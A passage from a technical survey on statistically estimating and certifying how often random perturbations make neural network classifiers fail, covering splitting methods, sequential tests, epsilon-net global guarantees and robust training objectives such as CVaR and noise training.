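Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property missed 8 of the 172, while splitting found a violation of every one. Both methods returned an estimate of zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

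By the 3/N rule, each of the eight missed properties probably has a failure probability below 3 in 10 billion. Thirty repeated runs of splitting gave nearly identical estimates, but Webb and colleagues could check them against plain sampling only where p was above about 3 in 10 million. For rarer violations, the only evidence of accuracy is that the estimates varied little between runs.

Splitting also worked on image networks. On the network with 2 million weights, it took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Splitting needed more moves per round for images with more pixels.

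Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier's failure probabilities during training for worst-case robustness up to an L∞ radius of 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At radius 0.1, the failure probabilities were already very low when this training began. At 0.2 they fell as training went on, but at 0.3 they began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The verifier used for comparison ran out of memory at the two larger radii.

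### Why an estimate of zero is not a proof

When splitting finds a failing perturbation, running the network on it once confirms the failure. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence, because the true probability may be positive but below the stopping threshold, or the moving copies may have missed a failing region whose probability is well above it.

Suppose that one perturbation in a billion causes a failure, and that these all lie in a small pocket surrounded by perturbations with low scores. The 10,000 starting points will almost certainly miss the pocket. After the first round, the level may already be higher than the scores around the pocket, in which case short steps can no longer cross into it. The copies then gather wherever else scores are high. If scores there never reach zero, the program estimates the failure probability as zero. Three billion plain draws would find a failure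 with 95% probability.

A better sampling method cannot remove this risk for every network. Suppose the ball is divided into a trillion cells of equal probability, and one network never fails, while another has identical outputs except in one randomly chosen cell, where it always fails. A program that makes a million runs has at most a one-in-a-million chance of entering that cell, whichever inputs it uses. Otherwise it gets the same outputs from both networks and cannot distinguish them. A guarantee that covers every network therefore takes on the order of 1/p runs. Splitting can be faster only when the scores outside the failing region guide the sampling towards it.

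Splitting can use a classifier's outputs as a ready-made score. Nobody designed these outputs to rise steadily on the way to an error, but they often do if decision boundaries are as close to flat in random directions as the measurements by Ford and colleagues suggest. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), which applies splitting to breakdowns of engineered systems, notes that the method becomes more efficient the better the score reflects the chance of reaching the rare event, and that good scores are hard to find.

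Even when the copies reach the failing region, the estimate can be biased. Splitting is unbiased if the score varies continuously and each round starts from a perfect sample of the perturbations above the level. But after a limited number of moves, copies are still close to their parents and to each other. Webb and colleagues found that more moves reduced the bias. Keeping a quarter or a half of the perturbations instead of a tenth increased it, probably because errors build up over more rounds. An event of probability 10⁻¹² takes about 40 rounds if half survive each time. Close agreement between runs does not rule out bias, since every run may miss the same region.

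Importance sampling, which Bai and colleagues use, also depends on finding every important failing region, because it draws mainly from those regions and weights the failures to correct for drawing them too often. In the example with the flat boundary, the tester could centre the noise on the nearest point of the boundary. Half of all draws would then fail, each with a weight of at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and about 800 draws would estimate p = 10⁻¹² with a standard error of 10% of p.

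If a second failing region lies about as close on another side, draws centred on the first will rarely hit it. The estimate is then usually too low, but an occasional hit has such a large weight that it makes the estimate far too high. Bai and colleagues avoid this by using an optimization program to find the nearest failing point, excluding the half-space behind it and searching again until no failing points are left. They prove that the resulting estimator is efficient for very rare failures. But the proof requires Gaussian noise (or a mixture of Gaussians) and a piecewise linear model such as a ReLU network, and the program requires the model's weights. Finding the nearest failing points is also a hard optimization problem, similar to worst-case verification.

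### Last-particle splitting

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a test with a stated error rate. In each round, the method removes only the perturbation with the lowest score (the "last particle"), replaces it with a copy of a survivor, and moves the copy while keeping its score above the removed one's. If every replacement were an independent draw from the perturbations that score above the removed one, the number of removals before all particles are failures would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where N is the number of particles and p is the failure probability.

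The user chooses a critical probability and an error rate α. With two particles and a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰, the mean number of removals before stopping is 138 if p equals the critical probability. The chance of getting through 167 removals without stopping is then about 1%, and it is smaller if p is larger. For α = 1%, the test therefore certifies the input after 167 removals and is wrong at most 1% of the time when p is above 10⁻³⁰. With 40 moves per replacement, this takes about 6,700 runs of the network, compared with 3 × 10³⁰ under the 3/N rule.

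Two particles are enough for a test but not for a useful estimate. The number of removals typically varies by about 12 between runs, and each removal halves the estimate, so at this level the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of thousands.

The 1% also depends on the replacements being independent. With two particles, every replacement starts as a copy of the only survivor. Tit and colleagues prove that the error rate approaches α as the number of moves grows, but not that 40 moves are enough. They confirmed the rate by simulation with Gaussian noise and a linear score, where the program can draw fresh particles directly, without the moves.

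Tit and colleagues' results on ACAS Xu give some reason for doubt. The test certified 118 of 225 combinations of network and property at a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. These included all 107 that a complete verifier had proved, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine to a critical probability that was not low enough.

That would require extremely small failing regions. If the five inputs are uniformly distributed, a box with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ has sides of about one ten-billionth of the allowed range, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hardly resolve. The violations may instead lie exactly on the edge of the allowed inputs, where they have probability zero, or the particles may have missed larger failing regions. Ten repeated runs gave the same verdicts, so if the particles did miss larger regions, they missed them every time, and the stated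 error rate did not hold.

The method is fast enough for large image networks. On 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly, it certified 81% at a radius of 0.02 and 59% at 0.06, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. It averaged 1,100 to 1,600 runs per image.

Webb et al. and Tit et al. both suggested choosing better moves by using the network's gradient, which shows how the score changes with each input value. According to Zhao, Tit et al.'s follow-up paper of 2023 does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and is highly efficient. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves a particle as if it were a ball rolling over a landscape, so it can travel far in one move and still land somewhere acceptable. Using gradients requires access to the network's weights, whereas ordinary splitting needs only its outputs. Gradients also help little when the network's output changes in steps, as in the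 digit classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white.

### Tests that stop early

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that uses plain sampling to decide whether p is below a given limit and stops early when the answer is clear. It first tests easy claims, such as that p is far below or far above the limit. If neither test is conclusive, it tests claims closer to the limit. The tool divides the permitted error rate α among all the tests it might run, so the chance of any wrong answer stays below α.

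Suppose the limit is 10% and p is really 30%. PROVERO needs 4,246 draws to return "no" with 99% confidence. The formula that Baluta and colleagues use as their baseline would require 55 million draws to estimate p to within 0.05 percentage points before comparing it with the limit.

The guarantee allows either answer when p falls in a gap just above the limit. In the strictest experiment, the limit was 0.01% and the gap was 0.1 percentage points wide, so a "yes" rules out only values above 0.11%, eleven times the limit. PROVERO used about 80,000 draws per image in this experiment, which Baluta and colleagues report as 687 times fewer than the baseline. But the baseline uses far more draws than necessary. An exact binomial test that draws 10,600 perturbations and answers "yes" if at most four fail has the same 1% error rates. PROVERO's advantage is greatest when p is far from the limit and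 the limit is not close to zero.

Baluta and colleagues also used PROVERO to look for the largest radius at which fewer than about one perturbation in a thousand was harmful. They compared this noise radius with the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack needed, using 25 images for each of 38 networks. The average correlation was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another. Nearly flat decision boundaries would produce such correlations, because the two radii would then differ by a roughly constant factor. Baluta and colleagues suggest using the noise radius to compare networks as well, but their correlations are between images within one network, and the factor may differ from one network to another.

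### Rotations, blur and other functional changes

A camera on a bumpy road may rotate or blur a picture, which changes many pixels by large amounts. Such changes don't fit in a small norm ball, but sampling still works if a program can generate them at random. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) draws a random angle, scale, colour shift or amount of blur, applies it to the image and counts how often the prediction changes or comes close to changing.

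The tool PRoA keeps sampling until it can decide whether the failure probability is below a tolerance ρ. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the tester fixes the number of draws in advance. A tester who checks the bound after every draw and stops when it looks good has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. PRoA therefore uses an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at all sample sizes at once. After 10,000 draws at 99.99% confidence, the adaptive version's margin is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary inequality.

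This is precise enough for the 5% tolerance in the experiments, but not for rare failures. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, however few failures occur. To show that p is below 10⁻⁶, PRoA would need about 10 trillion draws without a failure, while the exact binomial bound needs 9 million at the same confidence.

PRoA also counts some harmless changes as failures, so its certified figures are conservative. It requires every class probability to move by less than half the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the two highest are 60% and 30%, the limit is 15 points, so a rotation that raises the winning class from 60% to 90% counts as a failure.

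The table shows results for ResNet18, a small image network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The certified columns give the share of images for which PRoA established, with 99.99% confidence for each image, that the failure probability is below 5%.

| Change | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, adversarial training | Accuracy under random changes, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 32.0% | 15.4% | 76.8% |
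| Brightness and contrast | 84.1% | 35.7% | 92.7% |
| Saturation | 96.4% | 80.3% | 93.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 3.4% | 18.8% | 18.1% |

Adversarial training against small L2 perturbations made the network less robust to every change in the table except blur. For rotation, the average accuracy is 76.8%, but most images fail on more than a few per cent of angles. For saturation, the certified share is higher than the accuracy. This is possible because PRoA compares each prediction with the network's own prediction on the original image, which may be wrong.

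### What the estimators assume and guarantee

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with exact bound | Independent draws | Upper bound on p with confidence 1 − α | 3/p at 95%, if no failures occur |
| PROVERO | Independent draws | Correct answer with confidence 1 − α, except in a gap above the limit | Few if p is far from the limit |
| PRoA | Independent draws | Bound that holds whenever sampling stops | About 10/ρ² at 99.99%, if no failures occur |
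| Multi-level splitting | Scores lead to failures, and moves mix well | None for a limited number of moves | Grows with log(1/p) |
| Last-particle splitting | Replacements are as good as fresh draws | At most a share α of false certificates | Grows with log(1/p) |

A tester can combine plain sampling with splitting. Three million random draws without a failure bound p at 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence for any network. If splitting then gives an estimate of 10⁻¹², this suggests that p is far below the bound, but the extra factor of a million depends on the scores and moves used in splitting. Each method's developers measured its speed and accuracy themselves, on different networks and hardware. In 2025, Zhao listed a common benchmark for such estimators among the open problems.

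All five methods also require a perturbation distribution that the tester can sample from, though *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution is unknown.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use plain sampling to measure a different quantity. They add Gaussian noise to a whole data set, compute the network's mean squared error, and find the value that this error stays below in 95% of noise draws. The remaining 5% is a share of noise draws, so it corresponds to p, not α, although Levene and Harris describe it as a confidence level.

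For a network that reads handwritten digits, this value reached twice the noise-free error when the noise was about 0.15 of each pixel's standard deviation. For a heart-disease classifier, it stayed below twice the noise-free error even when the noise was a full standard deviation.

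## Sampling guarantees for the whole input distribution

To make a claim about untested inputs, a tester can draw many inputs at random, run a local robustness check on each and count the failures. The binomial reasoning from the previous section then applies to inputs instead of perturbations.

### 299 inputs without a failure

Suppose a share b of the input distribution would fail the check. A random input passes with probability 1 − b, so N independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − b)^N. If b were 1%, the probability of 299 passes in a row would be

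0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%,

and a larger b would make it smaller still. A tester who sees 299 passes and no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the distribution would fail. (298 inputs are just too few, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is 5.004%.) The 1% is a share of inputs, so the next input may still fail, even if the tester proved all 299 robust.

Few networks would pass all 299 checks at a useful radius. The threshold classifier, for example, fails on 20% of inputs at r = 0.1. The tester can instead measure each input's robust radius, the distance to the nearest point with a different label, and take the smallest of the 299. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of inputs have a smaller radius. This guarantee holds even though the radius is chosen after seeing the data, because the claim is wrong only if all 299 draws missed the least robust 1% of inputs, which has a probability of 4.95%.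 For the threshold classifier, the smallest of 299 radii averages about 0.0017.

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use ranked radii to compare networks. Their margin is the radius that a chosen share of correctly classified inputs, such as 95%, reach or exceed. A random sample of 20 images has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of the least robust 5%, so the smallest of 20 radii is not a reliable lower bound on the margin. A lower bound with 95% confidence requires 59 images. In tests on three digit classifiers, comparing networks by ranked radii took at least 200 images to show which of two had the larger margin. About 100 were enough under the assumption that radii follow a log-normal distribution, but a fitted curve is hard to trust for much rarer failures because there are few data to check it against.

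### ε-nets: one sample for every radius and every score

The smallest radius in a sample mostly reflects inputs right beside a decision boundary. Athavale and colleagues dealt with such inputs by exempting those on which the network has low confidence. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, turned that condition into a probabilistic one. Let c(x) be the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label, which we call its score to avoid confusion with statistical confidence. Let R(x) be the robust radius according to a local robustness oracle, which is any program that searches around x and returns a distance to the nearest change of label. The classifier is approximately globally robust at radius r and score κ if

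Pr over x [ R(x) < r, given that c(x) ≥ κ ] < τ,

where τ is the share of exceptions allowed. "Probably" refers to the sample, which leads to a true statement with probability at least 1 − α.

Blohm and colleagues plot each input as a point in a plane, with its score on the horizontal axis and its radius on the vertical axis. The counterexamples for a pair (r, κ) are the points with radius below r and score at least κ, which form a corner region. For a given family of regions, an ε-net is a finite set of points with at least one point in every region of probability ε or more. If the sample is an ε-net for the corner regions, any corner region without a sampled point has probability below ε, so the tester can choose r and κ after seeing the sample.

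A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − α if

s ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) × [ ln(1/α) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)) ],

where d is the VC dimension of the family of regions. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the sample misses a corner of probability ε or more. A second sample of the same size would very probably hit that corner at least εs/2 times. If we pool both samples and split them at random into two halves, the chance that all these hits land in the second half is at most 2^(−εs/2). Corner regions can pick out at most (2s)^d different subsets of the 2s pooled points, so the chance that this happens for any corner is at most (2s)^d × 2^(−εs/2). Setting this equal to α and solving for s gives the formula, apart from its last term, which corrects for "very probably".

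The VC dimension of the corner regions is 2. A corner can exclude one point and keep all the others only if that point has the largest radius or the lowest score, so corners cannot shatter three points. This holds whether the inputs have two dimensions or 150,528, because the corners lie in the plane of scores and radii. The input dimension still affects the oracle, which must search a ball in the original space.

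For ε = 1% and α = 5%, the factor in front is 288.5 and ln(1/α) is 3.00. The sample size s appears on both sides, so we solve for it by trial and error. At s = 6,315, the term 2 ln(2s) is 18.89, and 288.5 × 21.88 is about 6,314, so 6,315 inputs are enough. This is 21 times the simple count of 299, which covers only one score threshold fixed in advance.

The formula requires more inputs than most users need. A tester could fix 100 score thresholds beforehand, divide the 5% equally among them and take the smallest radius above each threshold. This method needs 757 inputs, because 0.99⁷⁵⁷ is below 0.05%. The ε-net's advantage over it is that the ε-net also covers thresholds chosen later.

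### From a corner to a radius for a new input

The net bounds the probability that an input has both a high score and a small radius. To bound the conditional probability in the definition, Blohm and colleagues divide ε by a lower bound on the share of inputs that score at least κ, and they estimate this lower bound from the same sample. With ε = 0.01%, the guaranteed τ is 0.02% if half of all inputs reach κ, but 1% if only one in a hundred does. They give no conditional guarantee if the share of inputs that reach κ is below a chosen minimum.

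They then build a map from scores to radii, which assigns a new input with score κ the smallest radius found among sampled inputs that scored κ or more. The conditional guarantee applies to all inputs that score κ or more as a group, and those that score exactly κ may be less robust than the rest. The probability that a random input's radius is smaller than the one the map assigns is less than ε times the number of steps in the map. A map with 60 steps and ε = 0.01% therefore fails on less than 0.6% of inputs. Rounding radii down reduces the number of steps and keeps the guarantee valid.

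Blohm and colleagues tested this in 230 runs on 40 networks, half of them adversarially trained. One oracle was projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier, with ε = 0.01% and 989,534 inputs per run. The other was auto_LiRPA, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds layer by layer, with ε = 0.25% and 31,635 inputs. They then checked each map on 10,000 test images.

| Network | Weights | Oracle | Guaranteed τ | Worst share on test images | Runs within limits | Minutes per run |
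|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, MNIST | 39,000 | Verifier | 5% | 0.13% | 50 of 50 | 8 |
| Feed-forward, MNIST | 39,000 | Attack | 1% | 1.65% | 44 of 50 | 0.2–0.3 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 1.7 million | Verifier | 5% | 0.34% | 28 of 30 | 245 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 272,000 | Attack | 1% | 0.15% | 42 of 50 | 5–133 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 9.5 million | Attack | 1% | 1.70% | 47 of 50 | 39–308 |

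The guarantees held on the test images in 211 runs and failed in 19, but the failures are weaker evidence against the method than they appear. Near the highest score the map covers, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images remain, so two exceptions exceed 1%. The ResNet20 and ConvBig runs among the 19 failed only the check on the whole map. For ConvBig, the limit was 10 exceptions per step, but ε = 0.25% allows 25 in 10,000 images. Both failed ConvBig runs pass under that limit.

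Blohm and colleagues compare the scalability of their method with that of exact verifiers of global robustness, which they say are limited to networks with a few hundred weights. They also say that their method characterises robustness better than other sampling methods, but their experiments compare the maps only with test images.

A more serious problem is that the sample consisted of noisy copies of a much smaller set of photographs. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million fresh photographs, so they added Gaussian noise to held-out images, making about 99 copies of each of the 10,000 available for CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore covers only noisy copies of those 10,000 photographs, and extending it to new photographs requires a separate bound on how far the two distributions differ. Without noise, 10,000 independent photographs would support an ε no smaller than 0.72% at the same confidence.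 Dividing by the minimum share of 1% used in the experiments would give a τ of 72%, which is nearly useless.

### Drawing the input and the perturbation together

A tester can also skip the local check, draw one input and one perturbation, and see whether the label changes. If it stays the same for 299 independent pairs, the average failure probability over inputs and perturbations is at most 1% with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, presents guarantees for this average that apply to any classification or regression model and any random perturbation. These guarantees can use sampling alone or include results from methods that analyse single inputs. In a 2024 paper with the same title, Schumacher and Huber proved that the error becomes arbitrarily small with enough input data, and illustrated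 the bounds on models for MNIST, house prices and ImageNet.

As in the first section, Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average failure probability into a bound on the share of inputs with a high failure probability. If the average is at most 0.01%, then at most 1% of inputs have a failure probability above 1%. Bounding the average at 0.01% takes 29,956 sampled pairs of an input and a perturbation without a failure. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies Markov's inequality in the same way to control systems, with random states in place of inputs and random disturbances in place of perturbations.

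The alternative is to test each input separately. With 299 perturbations per input, a test detects an input whose failure probability is above 1% at least 95% of the time. Because the test can miss up to 5% of such inputs, the tester needs 314 inputs, or about 94,000 perturbed runs, to support the same claim. If no failure occurs, spreading the runs over as many inputs as possible therefore supports the claim with fewer runs. But testing many perturbations per input shows which inputs are weak, and it still gives a useful result when a few inputs fail badly. If 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, the average failure probability is 1%, and Markov's inequality gives no information at a tolerance of 1%.

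### Robustness as a function of the tolerance

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most t, and plots this share against t as the "cumulative robustness function". Its value at each t corresponds to Robey and colleagues' ProbAcc score with tolerance t, except that the 2024 paper's experiments check whether predictions stay the same instead of whether they are correct.

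Inputs come from a probabilistic program, which generates each example through a series of random choices. For handwritten characters, these choices build each character much as a person would write it. The program can generate unlimited new inputs, so there is no shortage of held-out images, but the result then applies to generated characters rather than real ones.

At tolerances such as 10⁻¹⁵, plain sampling finds no failures and splitting takes too long to run on every input. The algorithm, called ACE, therefore extrapolates:

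1. Generate the inputs and draw 200 perturbations of each.
2. Record the mean and spread of the margin by which the best rival class trails the chosen one.
3. Treat the margins as normally distributed, which gives a first estimate of each failure probability.
4. Run splitting on a small subset and fit a straight line between the logarithms of the two estimates.
5. Use the line to correct the estimates for the remaining inputs.

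The table compares the methods on a classifier that distinguishes 50 kinds of character. Each method had roughly two hours. The table gives the estimated share of robust inputs and the standard deviation, in percentage points, over 30 repetitions.

| Method | Inputs | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% ± 4.5 | none found | none found |
| Splitting on every input | 70 | 94.9% ± 2.7 | 87.6% ± 3.5 | 76.4% ± 4.7 |
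| ACE, splitting on 60 | 800 | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 86.4% ± 0.9 | 73.5% ± 2.8 |

"None found" means that plain sampling, with 100,000 perturbations per input, could not estimate anything at that tolerance.

ACE benefits from extra inputs at 10⁻⁵, but at 10⁻¹⁵, doubling the inputs from 400 to 800 reduced the standard deviation only from 2.9 to 2.8, probably because most of the remaining error comes from the line fitted to 60 inputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran splitting with 200 particles and 10 moves per level, far fewer than Webb and colleagues used, which makes the bias discussed earlier more of a concern. The curve is an estimate, despite the word "certifying" in the paper's title, because they prove no confidence bound that covers errors in the splitting and the fitted line.

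*GREAT Score* (2023) also draws inputs from a generative model, but averages a local robustness score over them. Its theorem does state a confidence level. Estimating the mean score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 128,000 generated inputs.

### When the local check can be wrong

All the bounds that use a local check apply to the share of inputs that fail it, so what they imply about robustness depends on the check's errors. A verifier such as auto_LiRPA may compute a radius that is too small for a robust input, but never one that is too large. If 299 random inputs all pass, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the distribution is non-robust.

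An attack errs in the other direction, because it can miss failures. Suppose it misses a share m of non-robust inputs. The 299 passes then bound only the share that the attack would catch, b(1 − m), so

b ≤ 1% / (1 − m).

The bound is 2% if the attack misses half of all non-robust inputs and 10% if it misses nine in ten. If m is unknown, there is no bound below 100%, and drawing more inputs does not help, because the attack misses the same kinds of input each time. The 1% guarantees for VGG11 in the table therefore limit how often projected gradient descent succeeds within the stated radius, not how often an adversarial example exists there.

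*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) points out that accuracy under attack can also rank networks wrongly, because adversarial training may have prepared one of them for that particular attack. The share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, but it is often far below the accuracy under attack.

A sampling test has a known error rate if its draws are independent. If it has at most an α chance of passing an input whose failure probability exceeds the tolerance ρ, then the miss rate m is at most α. With α = 5%, 299 passes bound the share of inputs above the tolerance at 1.05%. Errors in the individual tests barely affect this bound because each input gets fresh perturbations. The guarantee is weaker than a verifier's because a passing input may still fail on a share ρ of its perturbations.

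If some inputs fail the test, the tester has to correct the observed pass rate. Let A be the share of inputs that truly meet the tolerance and P the share that pass. At most a share α of the others pass by mistake, so P ≤ A + α(1 − A), which gives

A ≥ (P − α)/(1 − α).

With P = 95% and α = 10%, A is at least 94.4%. At ρ = 10%, each input counted in A keeps its correct label under at least 90% of perturbations, so average accuracy under random perturbations is at least 0.9 × 94.4%, or about 85%.

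Mu and Lim use this kind of argument to bound the average, which they call tower robustness. Wang and colleagues call the same quantity total statistical robustness. A sign error in Mu and Lim's algebra puts 1 + α in the denominator instead of 1 − α, which leaves their lower bound valid but looser, at 69.5% in this example. At their default settings of 10% for both ρ and α, the bound cannot exceed 73.6% even for a perfect network. They report a bound above 90% for the best of six CIFAR-10 networks, which requires smaller settings.

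Their formula also treats the pass rate on the test images as the rate for the whole distribution. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) accounts for the sampling error. If 950 of 1,000 random examples have a certificate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate of at least 90.7% for the whole distribution, with 95% confidence. If each certificate allows 1% of perturbations to fail, the average success rate is at least 0.99 × 90.7%, or 89.8%. This calculation assumes that every certificate is correct, so certificates from a sampling test also need the correction for α.

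If the user only needs the average accuracy under random perturbations, a simpler test gives a tighter bound than local tests do. The user samples 10,000 random images and applies one random perturbation to each. If the network labels 91% of the perturbed images correctly, its average accuracy is above about 90.5% with 95% confidence. Local tests are worth running when the user needs to know how failures are spread across inputs.

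A tester can measure how often a fast robustness check is wrong by comparing it with a slower, reliable one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calibrates a fast proxy against a slower certificate, so that the probability of accepting a non-robust input stays below a chosen limit. This limit applies to the input distribution as a whole and does not certify any particular input that the proxy accepts. Unlike the map of Blohm and colleagues, the method does not link a network's score to a radius.

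## Training experiments: which methods make models robust to most perturbations

Sampling can estimate how often random perturbations change a network's predictions, but reducing that rate requires changing the network or how it is trained. Robust training methods differ in which perturbations of each image count towards the loss. Published results conflict on which method works best, partly because some scores exclude images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

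### From the worst loss to the worst tail

Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%. A network can err only when the correct label gets 50% or less, so any loss below 0.69 means the prediction is correct.

Adversarial training minimizes the average over training images of

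max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y),

where ℓ is the loss and δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. Robey and colleagues replaced the maximum with a level that only a few perturbations exceed:

u(ρ) = the smallest u for which Pr over δ [ ℓ(x + δ, y) > u ] ≤ ρ.

If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, then u(ρ) is 1 for an image that fails at tolerance ρ and 0 for one that passes. The average of u(ρ) over all images is therefore the share that fail, or 1 − ProbAcc(ρ).

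This level is awkward to minimize. It ignores how large the losses above it are, and it does not vary smoothly with the weights. Robey and colleagues therefore train on the average of the losses in the worst tail, which is never below u(ρ) and is its tightest convex upper bound. (A convex function has a single valley, so a search that keeps moving downhill will find the lowest point.) In finance, where the losses are sums of money, u(ρ) is the value at risk and the tail average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The tail average also equals

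CVaR = min over a of ( a + E over δ [ max(ℓ(x + δ, y) − a, 0) ] / ρ ).

Suppose ten equally likely perturbations of an image have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0, and ρ is 20%. Two losses may exceed the level u(ρ), so u(ρ) is 0.5. The two worst losses average 2.75. The formula gives the same value. At a = 0.5, the two excesses are 1.0 and 3.5, so the average excess over all ten perturbations is 0.45, and 0.5 + 0.45/0.2 = 2.75.

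The table compares this with other ways to summarize the same ten losses. The last column gives the weight of the worst perturbation in computing the network's update.

| Summary of the ten losses | Value | Weight of the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 10% |
| Level u(ρ) at ρ = 20% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Tail average (CVaR) at ρ = 20% | 2.75 | 50% |
| Entropic risk at t = 1 | 1.94 | 78% |
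| Entropic value at risk at ρ = 20% | 3.53 | 86% |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 100% |

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the tail average moves from the maximum to the mean. Entropic risk, (1/t) ln E[exp(tℓ)], covers the same range, approaching the mean as t goes to zero and the maximum as t grows. Robey and colleagues object that t does not clearly correspond to any share of perturbations, and that training becomes unstable when t is large. In the example, raising t from 1 to 2 increases the weight of the worst perturbation from 78% to 99%.

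The entropic value at risk (EVaR) adds a tolerance ρ to this idea. It is the lowest value over t of (1/t) ln( E[exp(tℓ)]/ρ ). EVaR is never below the tail average for the same ρ, and it depends on every loss, not only those in the tail. According to Zhao, the 2024 method PRASS trains on EVaR.

### The training loop

The algorithm of Robey and colleagues repeats these steps for each batch of training images:

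1. Draw M random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. For each image, count the losses at or above its current level a. If they make up more than a share ρ, raise a. If they make up less, lower it.
3. Repeat both steps a set number of times.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce the average excess of the losses above a.

If the level starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the ten losses above move it to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55. It stays there because exactly two losses are larger. (The real algorithm draws new perturbations each time, so its level keeps fluctuating.) Step 4 then ignores the eight smaller losses.

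Steps 1 to 3 search for a single number, and for any network this search has no local minimum other than the global one. Adversarial training has to search over thousands of colour values for the worst perturbation, and can get stuck at one that is far from the worst. But random draws seldom include perturbations from a small tail. With 20 perturbations per draw, as Robey and colleagues used, there is an 82% chance that none comes from the worst 1%, so the loop can only roughly target a tolerance as strict as ρ = 1%.

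### Noise training

Wang and colleagues train networks to minimize the average loss under random perturbations. They add one fresh random perturbation to each training image on each pass and otherwise train as usual, so the method takes no longer than standard training. One perturbation gives a poor estimate of a single image's average loss, but the errors largely cancel over a large dataset and many passes. Engineers had long added noise to training images to improve ordinary accuracy, and Wang and colleagues showed that doing so also directly minimizes this average loss.

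The experiments tested networks on handwritten digits with uniform noise of various radii. Networks trained on stronger noise did better on strong noise, often by more than a factor of ten, but lost some accuracy on clean digits. Training on Cauchy noise, a quite different distribution that occasionally produces very large values, also gave decent results on uniform noise, so the training noise need not exactly match the noise encountered in use.

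In another experiment, they multiplied the loss on the digit 8 by a hundred, as a designer might for pedestrians in front of a car. Standard training soon overfitted, with its loss still falling on the training images but rising on new ones. The noise-trained network ended with a lower loss on noisy test digits than the standard network had on clean ones.

### Looking for the widest region of errors

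AT-PR, a 2025 method that Zhao helped to develop, keeps the search of adversarial training but changes its target. Adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, which Zhao compares to the tallest peak in a landscape. A tall peak can be narrow, and removing it then hardly changes the failure probability. AT-PR looks for the widest peak instead. In symbols, it seeks the perturbation δ within the allowed radius that maximizes

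k, such that every input within distance k of x + δ is an error.

Suppose perturbations are uniform from −0.1 to 0.1 and a network makes errors in two intervals, from −0.081 to −0.079 with a very high loss and from 0.04 to 0.08 with a moderate loss. These intervals contain 1% and 20% of the perturbations. Adversarial training would pick a point in the narrow interval, and correcting the errors there would reduce the failure probability from 21% to 20%. AT-PR would pick 0.06, where k is 0.02, and correcting the errors around it would reduce the failure probability from 21% to 1%.

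For a large network, nobody can find exactly which error lies farthest from the decision boundary, so AT-PR approximates the search. It runs projected gradient descent from several starting points, estimates each resulting error's distance from the boundary, and trains on the one with the largest estimate.

The width of an error region is a much poorer guide to its probability for real images, because in thousands of dimensions even a wide ball of errors fills almost none of the volume of allowed perturbations. If AT-PR lowers the failure probability, this is probably because correcting an error deep behind a decision boundary pushes the whole boundary away from the image.

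### Probabilistic adversarial training

In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proposed to train on random samples of harmful perturbations. Their program starts from a random image and takes 100 small steps, each with a little added noise. The steps pull the image towards the original x and towards a higher loss. The resulting images z follow, approximately, a distribution proportional to

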